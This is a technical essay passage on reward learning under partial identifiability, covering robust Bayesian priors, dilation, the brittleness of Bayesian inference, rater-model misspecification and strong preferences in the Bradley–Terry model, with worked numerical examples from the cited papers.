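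Many different reward functions rank trajectories in the same order. Suppose a household robot gets about five extra points for entering the kitchen and loses five for leaving it. The extra points cancel whenever the robot goes in and comes out, so they give it no reason to change its route. Potential shaping generalizes this example. It assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless trajectory, these additions sum to −Φ(starting state). The total rewards of all trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and their order stays the same.

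Leaving aside steps that can never occur, the main results are these:

| Feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs at random in a known way | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ |
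| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Always the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones under the Bradley–Terry model, because how often a rater picks A over B shows how far A's reward exceeds B's. A rater who never errs would pick A every time, whether the difference was one point or three. This advantage disappears if the noise follows some other pattern, and Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on the assumed noise model.

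When outcomes are uncertain, it matters how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes as good, middling and bad. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do scores of 10, 1 and 0. Suppose also that the system can either have the middling outcome for certain or toss a fair coin between the other two. The coin toss has an expected score of 5 under both sets of scores, so the system should take the middling outcome if that outcome scores 9 and toss the coin if it scores 1.

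A feasible set with many reward functions may still be harmless. Skalse and colleagues count feedback as sufficient for a purpose if every reward function consistent with it leads to the same answer. By that standard, most types of feedback they study are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the feedback was collected, but noiseless comparisons are not.

Moving the system to a new environment is riskier. Suppose a mopping robot's action leaves the floor clean half the time and wet half the time in one building. One reward function gives 1 point for either result, and another gives 2 for clean and 0 for wet. Both average 1, so no demonstration in that building can separate them. In a building where the same action leaves the floor wet nine times out of ten, the first still averages 1, but the second averages 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations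 in one environment may not constrain an action's average reward at all in another environment where its consequences differ. Their proof requires that rewards can depend on the resulting state, as they do in this example.

### Wanting something and being bad at getting it

All these results assume that the designer knows how a person's reward function produces behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* drops this assumption. It represents a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

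Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces what the person did. More troublingly, one can reverse both the reward function and the planner. A rater who keeps picking candid answers may want candour and choose well, or may want flattery and reliably choose the wrong answer. Watching the person in more environments can resolve some of the ambiguities in the table, but not necessarily this one.

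A prior favouring simple explanations gives little reason to reject the second story, even though that story seems absurdly complicated. The paper tests this with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed planner is the original planner plus a very short instruction to flip the sign of the reward first, so the reversed pair is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one.

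Other absurd pairs are nearly the simplest of all. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward function that is zero everywhere. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants precisely what they did at each moment. Every pair that fits the person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and these two contain little else.

The paper also conjectures that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because someone who already knew the sensible pair could design a language in which its program is one character long.

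People can infer each other's wishes, and they often agree about them. According to the paper, this is possible because they share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and these assumptions don't come from observation alone. A designer has to put similar assumptions into the prior or the rater model.

If the class of priors in a robust Bayesian analysis can favour any planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour, then for every reward function it can favour, it can also favour the negative. Any range for how much better one policy is than another is then symmetric around zero, so no amount of observed behaviour can settle which policy the person prefers. To get a useful range, the analyst has to make some assumption about what the feedback means.

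### The choice with the smallest worst-case loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the designer to state that assumption for each piece of feedback. Write J(π; r) for the expected return of policy π under reward function r, and G(ω; r) for the return of a trajectory ω. If the designer assumes that a demonstrator's policy πE is optimal, the feasible set is

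{r : J(πE; r) = max over π of J(π; r)}

If the demonstrator may fall short of the optimum by up to t, the condition becomes J(πE; r) ≥ max J(π; r) − t. If the person prefers trajectory ω2 to ω1, the feasible set contains every r with G(ω1; r) ≤ G(ω2; r). With several pieces of feedback, the feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy all the conditions.

Most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one, which can go badly wrong. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any optimal demonstration, but a system that picked it would have no basis for ranking the expert's policy above a terrible one.

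Lazzati and Metelli instead define a loss for each use of a reward function. If the system has to plan, the loss is the return it gives up by following policy x instead of the best one, max J(π; r) − J(x; r). If it has to estimate how strongly a person prefers policy π1 to policy π2, the loss is the error in the estimate x, |x − (J(π1; r) − J(π2; r))|. If it has to recover the reward function, the loss is a distance between reward functions. The system then makes the choice that minimizes the largest loss over the feasible set.

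That smallest worst-case loss is the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for a given purpose. An optimal demonstration has zero uninformativeness for planning in the same environment, because copying the expert loses nothing under any feasible reward function. But the same demonstration may be nearly useless for estimating how much the person prefers one of two other policies.

This measure is less strict than the all-or-nothing test Skalse and colleagues use. Suppose two reward functions remain after the feedback. One gives the first of two actions 1 point and the second 0, while the other gives the first 0.98 and the second 1. They disagree about the best action, so the feedback fails the test, but a system that takes the first action loses at most 0.02.

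For a preference between two policies, let m and M be the smallest and largest values that the feasible set allows for the gap J(π1; r) − J(π2; r). The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is half the width, (M − m)/2. The Rob-ReL algorithm finds m and M by solving two convex optimisation problems, which have no false optima where a search could get stuck. At each step it adjusts the reward function to lower the gap (for m) or raise it (for M), and updates the penalties for violating the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computing time it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, although their bound on the number of trajectories includes the fifth power of a trajectory's length.

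The demonstration of Rob-ReL uses a small simulated road with three lanes, where each position holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. A fictional person, Alice, values these objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps. The true gap is 0.39. The algorithm receives six pieces of generated feedback that are consistent with Alice's values: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. It also receives the exact policies and the exact behaviour of the road, which a real system would have to estimate.

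Rob-ReL bounds the gap between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82. The actual error is 0.19. An estimate from an arbitrary member of the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it on people. The six pieces of feedback don't establish which policy Alice prefers, and 0.20 is the midpoint between two extremes. An overseer who saw only that number would probably misread it as evidence that she mildly prefers steering right.

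### A robust answer that the feedback contradicts

When the system has to output a reward function, the robust choice may lie outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two feasible reward functions. The actions are worth 1, 0 and 0.5 under the first function, and 0, 1 and 0.5 under the second. Taking either of the first two actions risks losing one point, while taking the third loses half a point in both cases. A reward function that reliably leads a planner to the third action must rank it above the other two, and neither feasible function does.

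Averaging the two doesn't help. In any average, the values of the first two actions add up to 1. At least one of them is therefore worth 0.5 or more, and the third action is never the only best one.

This resembles the chatbot that asks the rater first because asking is acceptable whichever answer the rater wants. Asking is sensible, but a reward function that ranks it first poorly describes a rater who wants one of the two answers. A designer could still defend using the robust reward function to control the system. Showing it to an overseer as "what the person probably wants" would be a mistake, because the feedback has already ruled it out.

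How much the robust choice improves on an arbitrary one depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the worst case can fall by at most half, as it did for Alice. The improvement can be much larger for planning, where the worst case falls from the largest possible loss to zero after the optimal demonstration.

Lazzati and Metelli use no prior. Their estimate for Alice would still be 0.20 even if everything known about people like her suggested that she loves balls. This is a strength when no prior is credible, but designers often know something, and ignoring it would be wasteful.

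### Doubting only what feedback cannot update

Robust Bayesian methods for set-identified models offer a way to use a prior without trusting all of it. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, start from the fact that a prior has two parts. In terms of reward functions, the posterior is

P(r | feedback) = P(r | its feasible set) × P(that feasible set | feedback)

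Here, for any possible feedback of the kind being collected, every reward function in a feasible set gives that feedback the same probability. Feedback can change the probability of each set, but not the relative probabilities of the reward functions within it, because Bayes' rule multiplies them all by the same likelihood. Giacomini and Kitagawa call the prior over sets revisable prior knowledge and the prior within each set unrevisable prior knowledge.

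The part of the prior that feedback cannot revise can make an answer look more precise than the feedback allows. Suppose the feedback can establish only that the value gap between two policies lies between −2 and 3. With a uniform prior over that range, even unlimited feedback gives a 95% interval from −1.875 to 2.875, and a prior concentrated near 1 gives a much narrower one. In both cases, only the prior excludes the rest of the range, which is consistent with the feedback.

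In the 2020 working paper of the same title, Giacomini and Kitagawa propose keeping one prior over the feasible sets, because its influence fades as data accumulate, and allowing every possible prior within each set. A statement's lower posterior is then the total posterior probability of the feasible sets in which the statement is true of every member. Every other set has a member that makes the statement false, and some allowed prior puts all of the set's probability on that member.

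For the chatbot, candour and its imitation form one feasible set and flattery forms another. After twenty comparisons, the first set has a posterior probability of 99.96%, so the probability of candour ranges from 0 to 99.96%. This range accurately describes what such comparisons can establish on their own, but it discards the designer's opinion that imitation is unlikely.

Contamination offers a compromise. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, describes a version of the ε-contamination class that leaves the probabilities of the feasible sets alone and contaminates only the distribution within each set. In the policy-gap example, suppose the reference prior gives an average gap of 1 within the feasible set. An adversary who controls a share ε can move that share to either end:

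lower mean = (1 − ε)·1 + ε·(−2) = 1 − 3ε

upper mean = (1 − ε)·1 + ε·3 = 1 + 2ε

With ε = 0.2 the posterior mean lies between 0.4 and 1.4, so the first policy looks better under every prior in the class. The lower end reaches zero at ε = 1/3, the breakdown ε for the sign, so a designer who would let an adversary control a third of the prior within this set can't say which policy the person prefers. With ε = 1 the reference prior has no influence, and the range is the whole interval from −2 to 3.

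More feedback of the same kind changes none of these numbers. Every member of the set predicts the feedback equally well, so the weight on the contamination stays at ε, whereas it can grow in Berger and Berliner's unrestricted class.

Feedback can still help by moving probability between sets. Suppose the gap in a second feasible set lies between 1 and 2 and averages 1.5. With ε = 0.2, the mean gap in that set lies between 1.4 and 1.6. If the two sets are equally probable, the overall mean lies between 0.9 and 1.5. If feedback raises the second set's probability to 90%, the range narrows to between 1.30 and 1.58, because the gap varies less in the second set.

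The same method with ε = 0.1 gives the imitation of candour a probability between 1.0% and 11.0% after twenty comparisons, almost as wide a range as the unrestricted class gave. But the probability of flattery becomes a single number, 0.04%, because this class assumes that the designer's original 10% was right. This assumption hardly matters after twenty comparisons, but a designer with only five should probably doubt both parts of the prior.

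### When a worst case after feedback is legitimate

Lim gives another reason to build the class this way. An analyst can choose a decision rule before seeing the data, judging each rule by its worst expected result over the priors, or can update every prior on the data first and then look for the worst case. The two methods agree when there is a single prior but can conflict when there is a class of priors, and some classes make the second method inconsistent with the analyst's own beliefs.

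In Lim's example, a decision maker must approve or reject a policy. A study estimates the policy's effect elsewhere, which is equally likely to be −2 or 2, and the effect here may differ from it by up to 1. The decision maker also believes that the effect here is zero on average. Before the study, approval therefore has an expected value of zero under every prior in the class.

Now suppose the study identifies the correct sign 90% of the time. The worst expected effect of approval is −2.4 after a bad result and 0.8 after a good one. These results are equally likely, so the worst cases average −0.8, even though the expected effect before the study was zero under every prior. No single prior in the class gives both worst cases, because the −2.4 comes from a prior with large effects in both directions and the 0.8 from one with small effects.

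Lim proves that the posterior classes average back to the original class, which removes this mismatch, if and only if the original class fixes the probabilities of the feasible sets and lets the distribution within each set vary independently of the others. The contamination class in the policy-gap example meets this condition, but the class in the approval example does not, because the zero-average belief links the distributions within the two feasible sets. Lim concludes that analysts should use worst cases computed after seeing the data only with classes that meet the condition. With those classes, more informative data never reduce the expected value of deciding this way.

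Berger and Berliner's unrestricted class fails the condition whenever the feedback is informative, because its priors can also differ in how much probability they give each feasible set. Its bounds still correctly describe what each prior implies after feedback. But an overseer who acts on the worst-case bound each time may be following a combination of beliefs that no single prior in the class contains.

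### Ranges too wide to act on

A practical designer may lose patience with ranges this wide. Six pieces of feedback about Alice didn't show whether she preferred right or left, and the full range for candour ran from 0 to almost 100%. When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of monetary policy, every 90% robust region that they reported included zero, and restrictions on the signs of effects contributed little by themselves. If the results usually leave open whether the answer is positive or negative, an overseer will soon stop reading them.

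Reporting a wide range at least stops the overseer from treating the designer's prior as evidence. In the monetary example, ordinary Bayesian answers based on sign restrictions alone depended largely on the part of the prior that the data could not revise. Assuming that certain effects were exactly zero narrowed the estimated set and made those answers less sensitive to the prior. The economists could then debate these assumptions openly.

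The width can also guide which feedback to collect. Lazzati and Metelli define the information gain of new feedback as how much it reduces uninformativeness, and they recommend asking the question with the largest guaranteed gain, whatever the answer. For the gap between −2 and 3, the uninformativeness is 2.5. Asking the person which of the two policies they prefer would narrow the range to either −2 to 0 or 0 to 3, so the uninformativeness would be at most 1.5. If the person can't judge whole policies, the designer can run the same calculation on easier questions.

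The chatbot's designer should show raters a blunt, incorrect answer beside a polite, correct one. Raters who want candour would then tend to choose differently from raters who want only the appearance of it.

But the rule can be too cautious. Suppose a "yes" to another question would narrow the gap to between 0.5 and 1.5, and a "no" would leave the range unchanged. The question's guaranteed gain is zero, so a designer following the rule would never ask it. But if the reference prior makes "yes" 90% likely, the expected uninformativeness after this question is 0.7, compared with at least 1 after the direct question about the policies. A designer who trusts the prior even moderately should ask it.

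Better feedback can't help when no behaviour would separate the candidate reward functions, as when different combinations of values and irrationality would produce the same behaviour. The designer can then narrow the range only by assuming more, for example that a demonstrator is optimal rather than within t of optimal. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this shrinks the error the designer can calculate but may increase the error from a false assumption, which nobody can measure. When a range narrows, an overseer should ask whether new feedback or a new assumption was responsible.

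Designers can express beliefs that fall between a single prior and complete doubt. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, say that both extremes can often represent a researcher's knowledge poorly, and they develop a method that uses partial beliefs about the unidentified part. Contamination within the feasible set expresses partial beliefs with one number, ε. In the policy-gap example, an overseer can choose between the policies without a narrow range, because at ε = 0.2 even the lower end favours the first. People may still disagree about whether ε = 0.2 allows for enough doubt, and more feedback of the same kind can't settle that.

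## Feedback that widens the range instead of narrowing it

Some feedback widens a range, and in certain cases every possible answer would widen it. Statisticians call this dilation. In 1967 I. J. Good argued that free information is always worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld recount that Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld raised dilation with Good in connection with this argument. In 1993 Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out when dilation occurs.

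### A rater who may be worse than chance

A designer wants to know whether a person would rather have blunt answers than gentle ones, and gives "yes" a probability of exactly one half. A rater who knows the person then reports on the question. Whichever answer is true, the report is correct with probability ρ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "yes" after the rater says yes is

½ρ / [½ρ + ½(1 − ρ)] = ρ

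and after the rater says no it is 1 − ρ. If the designer knows only that ρ lies between 0.4 and 0.9, a "yes" gives a range from 0.4 to 0.9 and a "no" gives a range from 0.1 to 0.6. Both ranges contain the original 0.5 with room to spare on either side. The overseer therefore knows before asking that the answer will replace a single number with a wide range.

This does not happen if ρ is at least 0.6. A "yes" then gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 and a "no" gives 0.1 to 0.4. These ranges are still wider than a single number, but a "yes" moves the whole range above one half and a "no" moves it below.

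The widening depends on whether the rater's accuracy, ρ, could be on either side of 0.5. An answer from a rater with an accuracy of 0.5 is no more informative than a coin toss, and a "yes" from a rater below 0.5 is evidence for "no". Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that a yes-or-no report can dilate a probability only if the class includes a distribution under which the report is irrelevant to the question. So a designer who can't rule out that a rater is worse than chance may not know whether a "yes" is evidence for "yes" or for "no". This can easily happen in reward learning. A hurried rater who favours long answers will be wrong more often than right when the shorter answer is better.

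Asking more raters of the same kind widens the range further. If three of them judge independently and all say yes, the range runs from 0.23 (for ρ = 0.4) to 0.999 (for ρ = 0.9). After ten yes answers out of ten, it runs from 0.02 to almost 1.

The obvious remedy is to test the raters on questions with known answers. A rater with an accuracy of 0.6 would get 17 or more right out of 20 less than 2% of the time, so a score of 17 is good evidence of a higher accuracy. But this evidence may not narrow the range of ρ. If the class of priors includes, for every ρ from 0.4 to 0.9, a prior that puts all its probability on that value, the prior on 0.4 stays there after any test score. Gong and Meng (2017) prove a general version of this in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. When an analyst updates every prior by Bayes' rule, a probability that starts with a range from 0 to 1 keeps that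 range, however strong the evidence. To narrow the range, the designer has to exclude low values of ρ by an ordinary significance test, or start with priors that spread their probability over more values.

Less dogmatic priors help a lot, because for a single report only the average value of ρ matters. If the reference prior gives an average accuracy of 0.8, and an adversary can place a tenth of that prior anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, the average and the probability of "yes" after a "yes" both lie between 0.76 and 0.81. The adversary would need to control more than three quarters of the prior to pull the average below one half. Dilation therefore requires both that a bad rater is possible and that the designer is unwilling to say how likely one is. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes a related remedy, which attaches degrees of confidence to the probabilities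 in a credal set, though its argument rests partly on a conjecture.

But test questions about values with known answers are hard to find, except where the answer is obvious. A rater's accuracy on obvious questions may be a poor guide to their accuracy on contested ones.

Dilation also depends on the kind of class. The adversary may be free to alter the probability of the value question itself, as in the unrestricted contamination class. For this example, Wasserman and Seidenfeld's condition for dilation then reduces to

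ε > 2ρ − 1

where ρ is now the accuracy under the reference prior. With an accuracy of 0.8, ε must exceed 0.6. With an accuracy of 0.55, anything above 0.1 is enough. The Bradley–Terry model predicts an accuracy of 0.55 when the better answer leads by a fifth of a point, so the danger is greatest in close comparisons.

The simplest density-ratio class never dilates, because feedback shifts its whole range of odds up or down without stretching it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, among classes built symmetrically around a uniform distribution, only density-ratio classes never dilate. They also find that richer feedback often prevents dilation. When the class fixes the prior probability of a set of hypotheses, the set can't dilate if some possible observation would favour every hypothesis inside it over every hypothesis outside it. They conclude that practitioners need not worry about dilation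 yet but should not dismiss it.

### When a wider range is a fault

For an overseer who follows the maximin rule, dilation gives free information a negative value. Suppose matching the person's taste is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. Before the report, a blunt answer and a gentle one are each worth exactly 0.5. After the report, going along with the rater is worth at least 0.4, and going against the rater is worth at least 0.1. If a safe fallback is worth 0.45, this overseer would reject it before the report and take it afterwards, whatever the rater said. Tossing a fair coin between the blunt and gentle answers would still guarantee 0.5, but it would be odd to get a report and then toss a coin. Weichselberger and Pöhlmann, who encountered dilation in an expert system, suggested not gathering the information that causes it.

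According to Gong and Meng, whether dilation is a fault depends on what the range is for. If the range describes what an analyst has inferred, as a confidence interval does, dilation is troubling because inference is usually meant to narrow the range. If its two ends are the prices at which someone would accept a bet, a wider range only means that the person declines more bets, and declining a bet loses no money.

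An overseer who approves an answer style only at 90% or more is in the same position as the bettor. Neither 0.5 nor a range from 0.4 to 0.9 is enough for approval, so dilation doesn't change the decision. This works only if declining does little harm, because a system that must choose an answer now can't wait for a narrower range. And an overseer who reads the range as a summary of the evidence may well conclude that the rater's answer contradicted something.

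Gong and Meng also compare other ways to update a class, using an old puzzle about three prisoners. One of prisoners A, B and C, chosen at random, will receive parole. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is the one receiving parole, the guard could have named either B or C, and would name B with some unknown probability δ. A's chance of parole was exactly 1/3 before the guard answered. It is now δ/(1 + δ), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The range would have been the same if the guard had named C.

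Two rival updating rules avoid this dilation. Whichever name A hears, Dempster's rule raises A's chance to 1/2 and the Geometric rule lowers it to 0. Both results are absurd, because A could have adopted the new number without asking. Someone who bet at both the old and the new odds would be certain to lose money. Gong and Meng report that the dilated range is the most widely accepted answer, but they warn that the upper ends after the two replies can't both be right, because the guard can't always name B and also always name C. The rater's ranges have the same restriction, because the probability of "yes" falls to 0.4 after a "yes" only if ρ is 0.4, and it falls to 0.1 after a "no" only if ρ is 0.9.

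In a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld, Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation reveals uncertainty that already existed. This seems right in the rater's case. The original 0.5 described only the value question and left out the designer's ignorance of how the rater's answers relate to it. An overseer who receives a range from 0.4 to 0.9 should therefore also learn that all of its width comes from doubt about the rater.

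### Opposite conclusions from nearly identical models

In the rater example, the class varied a single number. A much larger class can make the range as wide as possible, no matter how much data there is (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*).

In a reward-learning version of their main example, raters score an answer on a slider from 0 to 1, and the designer wants the average score in the whole population. The distribution of scores is unknown, so the designer needs a prior over distributions. A complete prior would have to cover infinitely many features of the distribution, so the designer instead specifies beliefs about the first k moments (the average score, the average squared score and so on). The class contains every prior that agrees with those beliefs.

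Owhadi and colleagues prove that if the slider records scores finely enough, the lower posterior value of the average is close to 0 and the upper one is close to 1, however large k is and however many raters respond. The result requires the beliefs about the moments to have a density, which rules out certainty about any of them. The average score is one of the specified features, so before the data every prior in the class gives it the same expected value. The data therefore widen the range from a single value to nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1, which Owhadi and colleagues describe as an extreme case of dilation.

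A similar result holds for small changes to a model. If an analysis starts from one model and one prior and allows every alternative within some distance of them, however small, then with precise enough data the posterior range covers every value that was possible under the original prior.

Their simplest example has one observation, at exactly 0.5. The original model is a family of smooth curves indexed by a number θ, with a uniform prior on θ, and its posterior average is 0.5. The altered model is the same except that, when θ is below 0.999, the curve drops to a billionth of its former height in a very narrow gap around 0.5. This makes the observation nearly impossible unless θ is at least 0.999. The posterior therefore moves to those values, where the average is close to 1, and the estimate jumps from 0.5 to nearly 1. A mirror-image alteration moves it to nearly 0.

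This is why more precise data can make the problem worse. The gap has to be wider than the measurement error. If the slider rounds scores to the nearest tenth, the gap must be about a tenth wide, which makes the altered model noticeably different from the original. If it records nine decimal places, the gap can be too narrow for anyone to notice.

More data can also make matters worse. In another example, the designer wants the share of scores above 0.75 and believes only that the average score should be about 0.375. Before the data, the expected share can be at most one half. Owhadi and colleagues then limit how much the models may disagree about the probability of the data. If all models agree exactly, the upper bound stays at one half, but the data teach the designer nothing. If each model can differ from a baseline by a factor of α in either direction, the upper bound becomes

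1 / (1 + 1/α²)

which is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. The reason is that a probability of one half means even odds, and the data can now multiply those odds by as much as α². If the disagreement applies to each data point separately, the factors multiply. A disagreement of only 10% per point raises the upper bound to 0.87 after 10 points and 0.99 after 25.

Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. A model can learn from data only if different hypotheses give the data different probabilities, and an adversary exploits those same differences.

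### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not apply to much of reward learning. Owhadi and colleagues say that Bayesian answers are stable when the number of possible outcomes is finite or when a finite list of unknown numbers describes everything in doubt. They illustrate this with a bag of 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one always lands heads. If a randomly chosen coin lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the trick coin is 91%. Miscounting the coins or overlooking a slight bias in the fair ones hardly changes this probability.

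A comparison between two answers has only two outcomes, so it is more like the coin example than the slider example. The three hypotheses about candour and flattery, with a fixed rater model, are also safe. The theorem matters more for feedback that takes continuous values, such as the exact path of a robot arm that someone has corrected by hand. Using a very fine discrete scale doesn't avoid the problem, since Owhadi and colleagues extend their warning to discretized versions of continuous problems.

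A critic might also object that the worst priors depend on the data, since nobody would propose a model with a gap at 0.5 before seeing an observation at 0.5. Owhadi and colleagues answer that robust Bayesian analysts always look for the worst prior after the data arrive, so this objection would dismiss the whole field. But an analyst can reject this class without rejecting the method. Nobody believes in a gap that happens to fit around the observation, just as nobody believes in a spike just outside a credible interval, and restricting the shape of the models could exclude such a gap.

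Owhadi and Scovel discussed such restrictions with readers of an online update, also called *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. Christian Hennig asked whether requiring smooth or single-peaked curves would prevent the sudden drops. Owhadi and Scovel replied by describing a later result of theirs, in which the instability has a different cause. Someone whose prior gives no probability to the region around the truth will never reach the truth, however much data they see. Moving a tiny share of the prior to that region is enough for them to reach it eventually, so two almost identical priors can give different answers even after unlimited data. Hennig replied that a sensible Bayesian would never rule out a serious candidate. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this works when the model is right and its parameters are bounded, but said that it does not prevent the instability when the model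 is wrong, even if the prior is smooth and looks reasonable.

Another reader, David Rohde, suggested dividing the scale into a few intervals. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that coarse enough data restore stability but reduce the ability to converge on the exact truth. A designer would probably lose little by replacing a slider with a five-point scale.

The guaranteed effect also requires extreme precision. For one score and a uniform distribution over the possible moments, a formula from Owhadi and colleagues gives a lower bound on the upper posterior average. With k = 1, it guarantees an upper value of 0.9 only if the slider is accurate to about one part in a million. With k = 3, the slider must be accurate to about three parts in a thousand trillion. Instability could begin at coarser scales than the formula guarantees, but no rater's slider needs to be nearly this precise.

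*Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that dilation persists in certain robust Bayesian models as data accumulate, so a designer can't assume it will go away. However, neither brittleness nor the rater example shows that wide ranges are permanent.

### Errors in the rater model that the range misses

A range can also be too narrow. Suppose the designer now assumes that raters are right 80% of the time and allows any prior from 1% to 99% on the value question, but the raters are right only 40% of the time on this question, perhaps because a confident tone misleads most of them. Of 100 independent reports, about 60 favour the wrong answer, giving it a lead of 20. Under the designer's assumption, each report in that lead multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by four, so the correct answer gets a probability below one in ten billion under every allowed prior. The overseer receives an extremely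 narrow range around the wrong conclusion.

A simple check would catch this error, since raters who are 80% accurate should hardly ever split 60 to 40. Owhadi and colleagues mention this kind of check, which compares the real data with artificial data generated from the model. But it would miss a worse error, in which raters are right only 20% of the time. They would split 80 to 20 in favour of the wrong answer, and the data would look exactly as the designer expected.

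Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in a model of a person's behaviour, such as a rater model, can lead to very large errors in the reward function inferred from that behaviour. These errors don't come from a shortage of data, because the paper assumes that the system observes the person's complete policy. A behavioural model passes their test if the reward function it infers is always within a chosen distance of the true one, even though a different model produced the behaviour. They give exact conditions for passing, which cover the most common models of noisily rational behaviour.

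Skalse and Abate's measure of distance makes this conclusion more worrying. Hong and colleagues used the ordinary squared difference between reward functions. By that measure, a reward function can be far from ten times itself, even though both rank every policy in the same order. Two very small reward functions can also be close together while ranking policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate first remove the differences that never affect the ranking, then scale both functions to the same size. Their distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when one is the negative of the other.

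Skalse and Abate also criticize the assumptions behind Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result, in which the expected error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues assumed a single best-fitting reward function, but most real problems have a large feasible set. Many of their results also relied on strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of the likelihood curves downward by at least a set amount. Skalse and Abate call this condition opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues left open whether it typically holds. The result may still describe some applications, but a designer can't count on it.

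A small error in the discount factor, one of the parameters they analyse, can have a large effect. Noisily rational behaviour is the same under a reward function and under that function with potential shaping, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), added. Say a person's discount factor is 0.95 per step and the designer assumes 0.96. The algorithm may then return a reward function with 0.96Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) added. At the person's real discount factor, only 0.95Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) is harmless. The remaining 0.01Φ(next state) is a reward for reaching particular states that isn't part of the person's preferences. Since Φ can be any size, this spurious reward can outweigh everything the person does want.

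The extra term has no effect on a system that keeps planning with a discount factor of 0.96 in the same environment. It causes problems when someone corrects the discount factor or reads the reward function as a description of the person. A prior that favours small rewards would keep Φ small, but the behaviour is not evidence that Φ is small.

Mistakes about what the person could have chosen can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 paper by Freedman and colleagues, which found that a wrong assumption about the available options is catastrophic in some cases. No model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so the practical question, raised in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is how much error a designer must remove before the inferences become accurate.

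### Strong preferences

The Bradley–Terry model has a weakness when raters nearly always agree. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how the model's prediction for one pair of answers depends on what it has learned about other pairs.

Let A and B be two acceptable answers and C a harmful one. Raters prefer A to C about 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time. Nobody has compared A with B, so the model infers that preference from the scores. One trained model estimates the preference for A over C at 99.99% and another at 98.01%, each within one percentage point of the data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model predicts that raters will prefer A to B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%.

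Near certainty, a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in score. If 98.01% of people prefer A to C, A leads C by 3.9 points, and if 99.99% do, A leads by 9.2. B leads C by 3.9 points, so A is tied with B in the first case and more than 5 points ahead in the second. It takes a lot of feedback to tell these cases apart. Even if the true preference for A over C were 98.01%, there would be about a 13% chance that 100 raters would all choose A.

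Xu and Kankanhalli tested the effect on a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it directly on artificial comparisons of dogs, cats and birds, without a separate reward model. In the training data, one animal beat a second in 99% of comparisons. They varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100%, in steps of five points, and included no comparisons between the first and the third. They asked each trained model for its preference 200 times. The models' learned preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data.

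The experiment supports the theory only in part, since some of the swings happened where the formula predicts none. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that existing biases in the chatbot and difficulties in training caused these. They also note that a chatbot trained on preferences need not behave exactly like a preference model, and that their analysis doesn't apply to people with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

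Using a class of priors would expose part of this problem. If 100 raters all choose A over C, the feedback fits a 5-point lead for A and a 10-point lead almost equally well. Different priors would then give very different answers about how A compares with B, and the overseer would see a wide range. A reward model's best fit alone would not show that range.

But the range would still depend on the Bradley–Terry curve being right at its extremes. If raters click at random 2% of the time, the probability that they choose A over C can't rise above 99%, however much better A is. An observed rate of 99% implies a lead of 4.6 points under the standard model, but it fits any very large lead once the model allows for random clicks. No prior over the scores can represent this possibility if the rater model leaves out random clicks.

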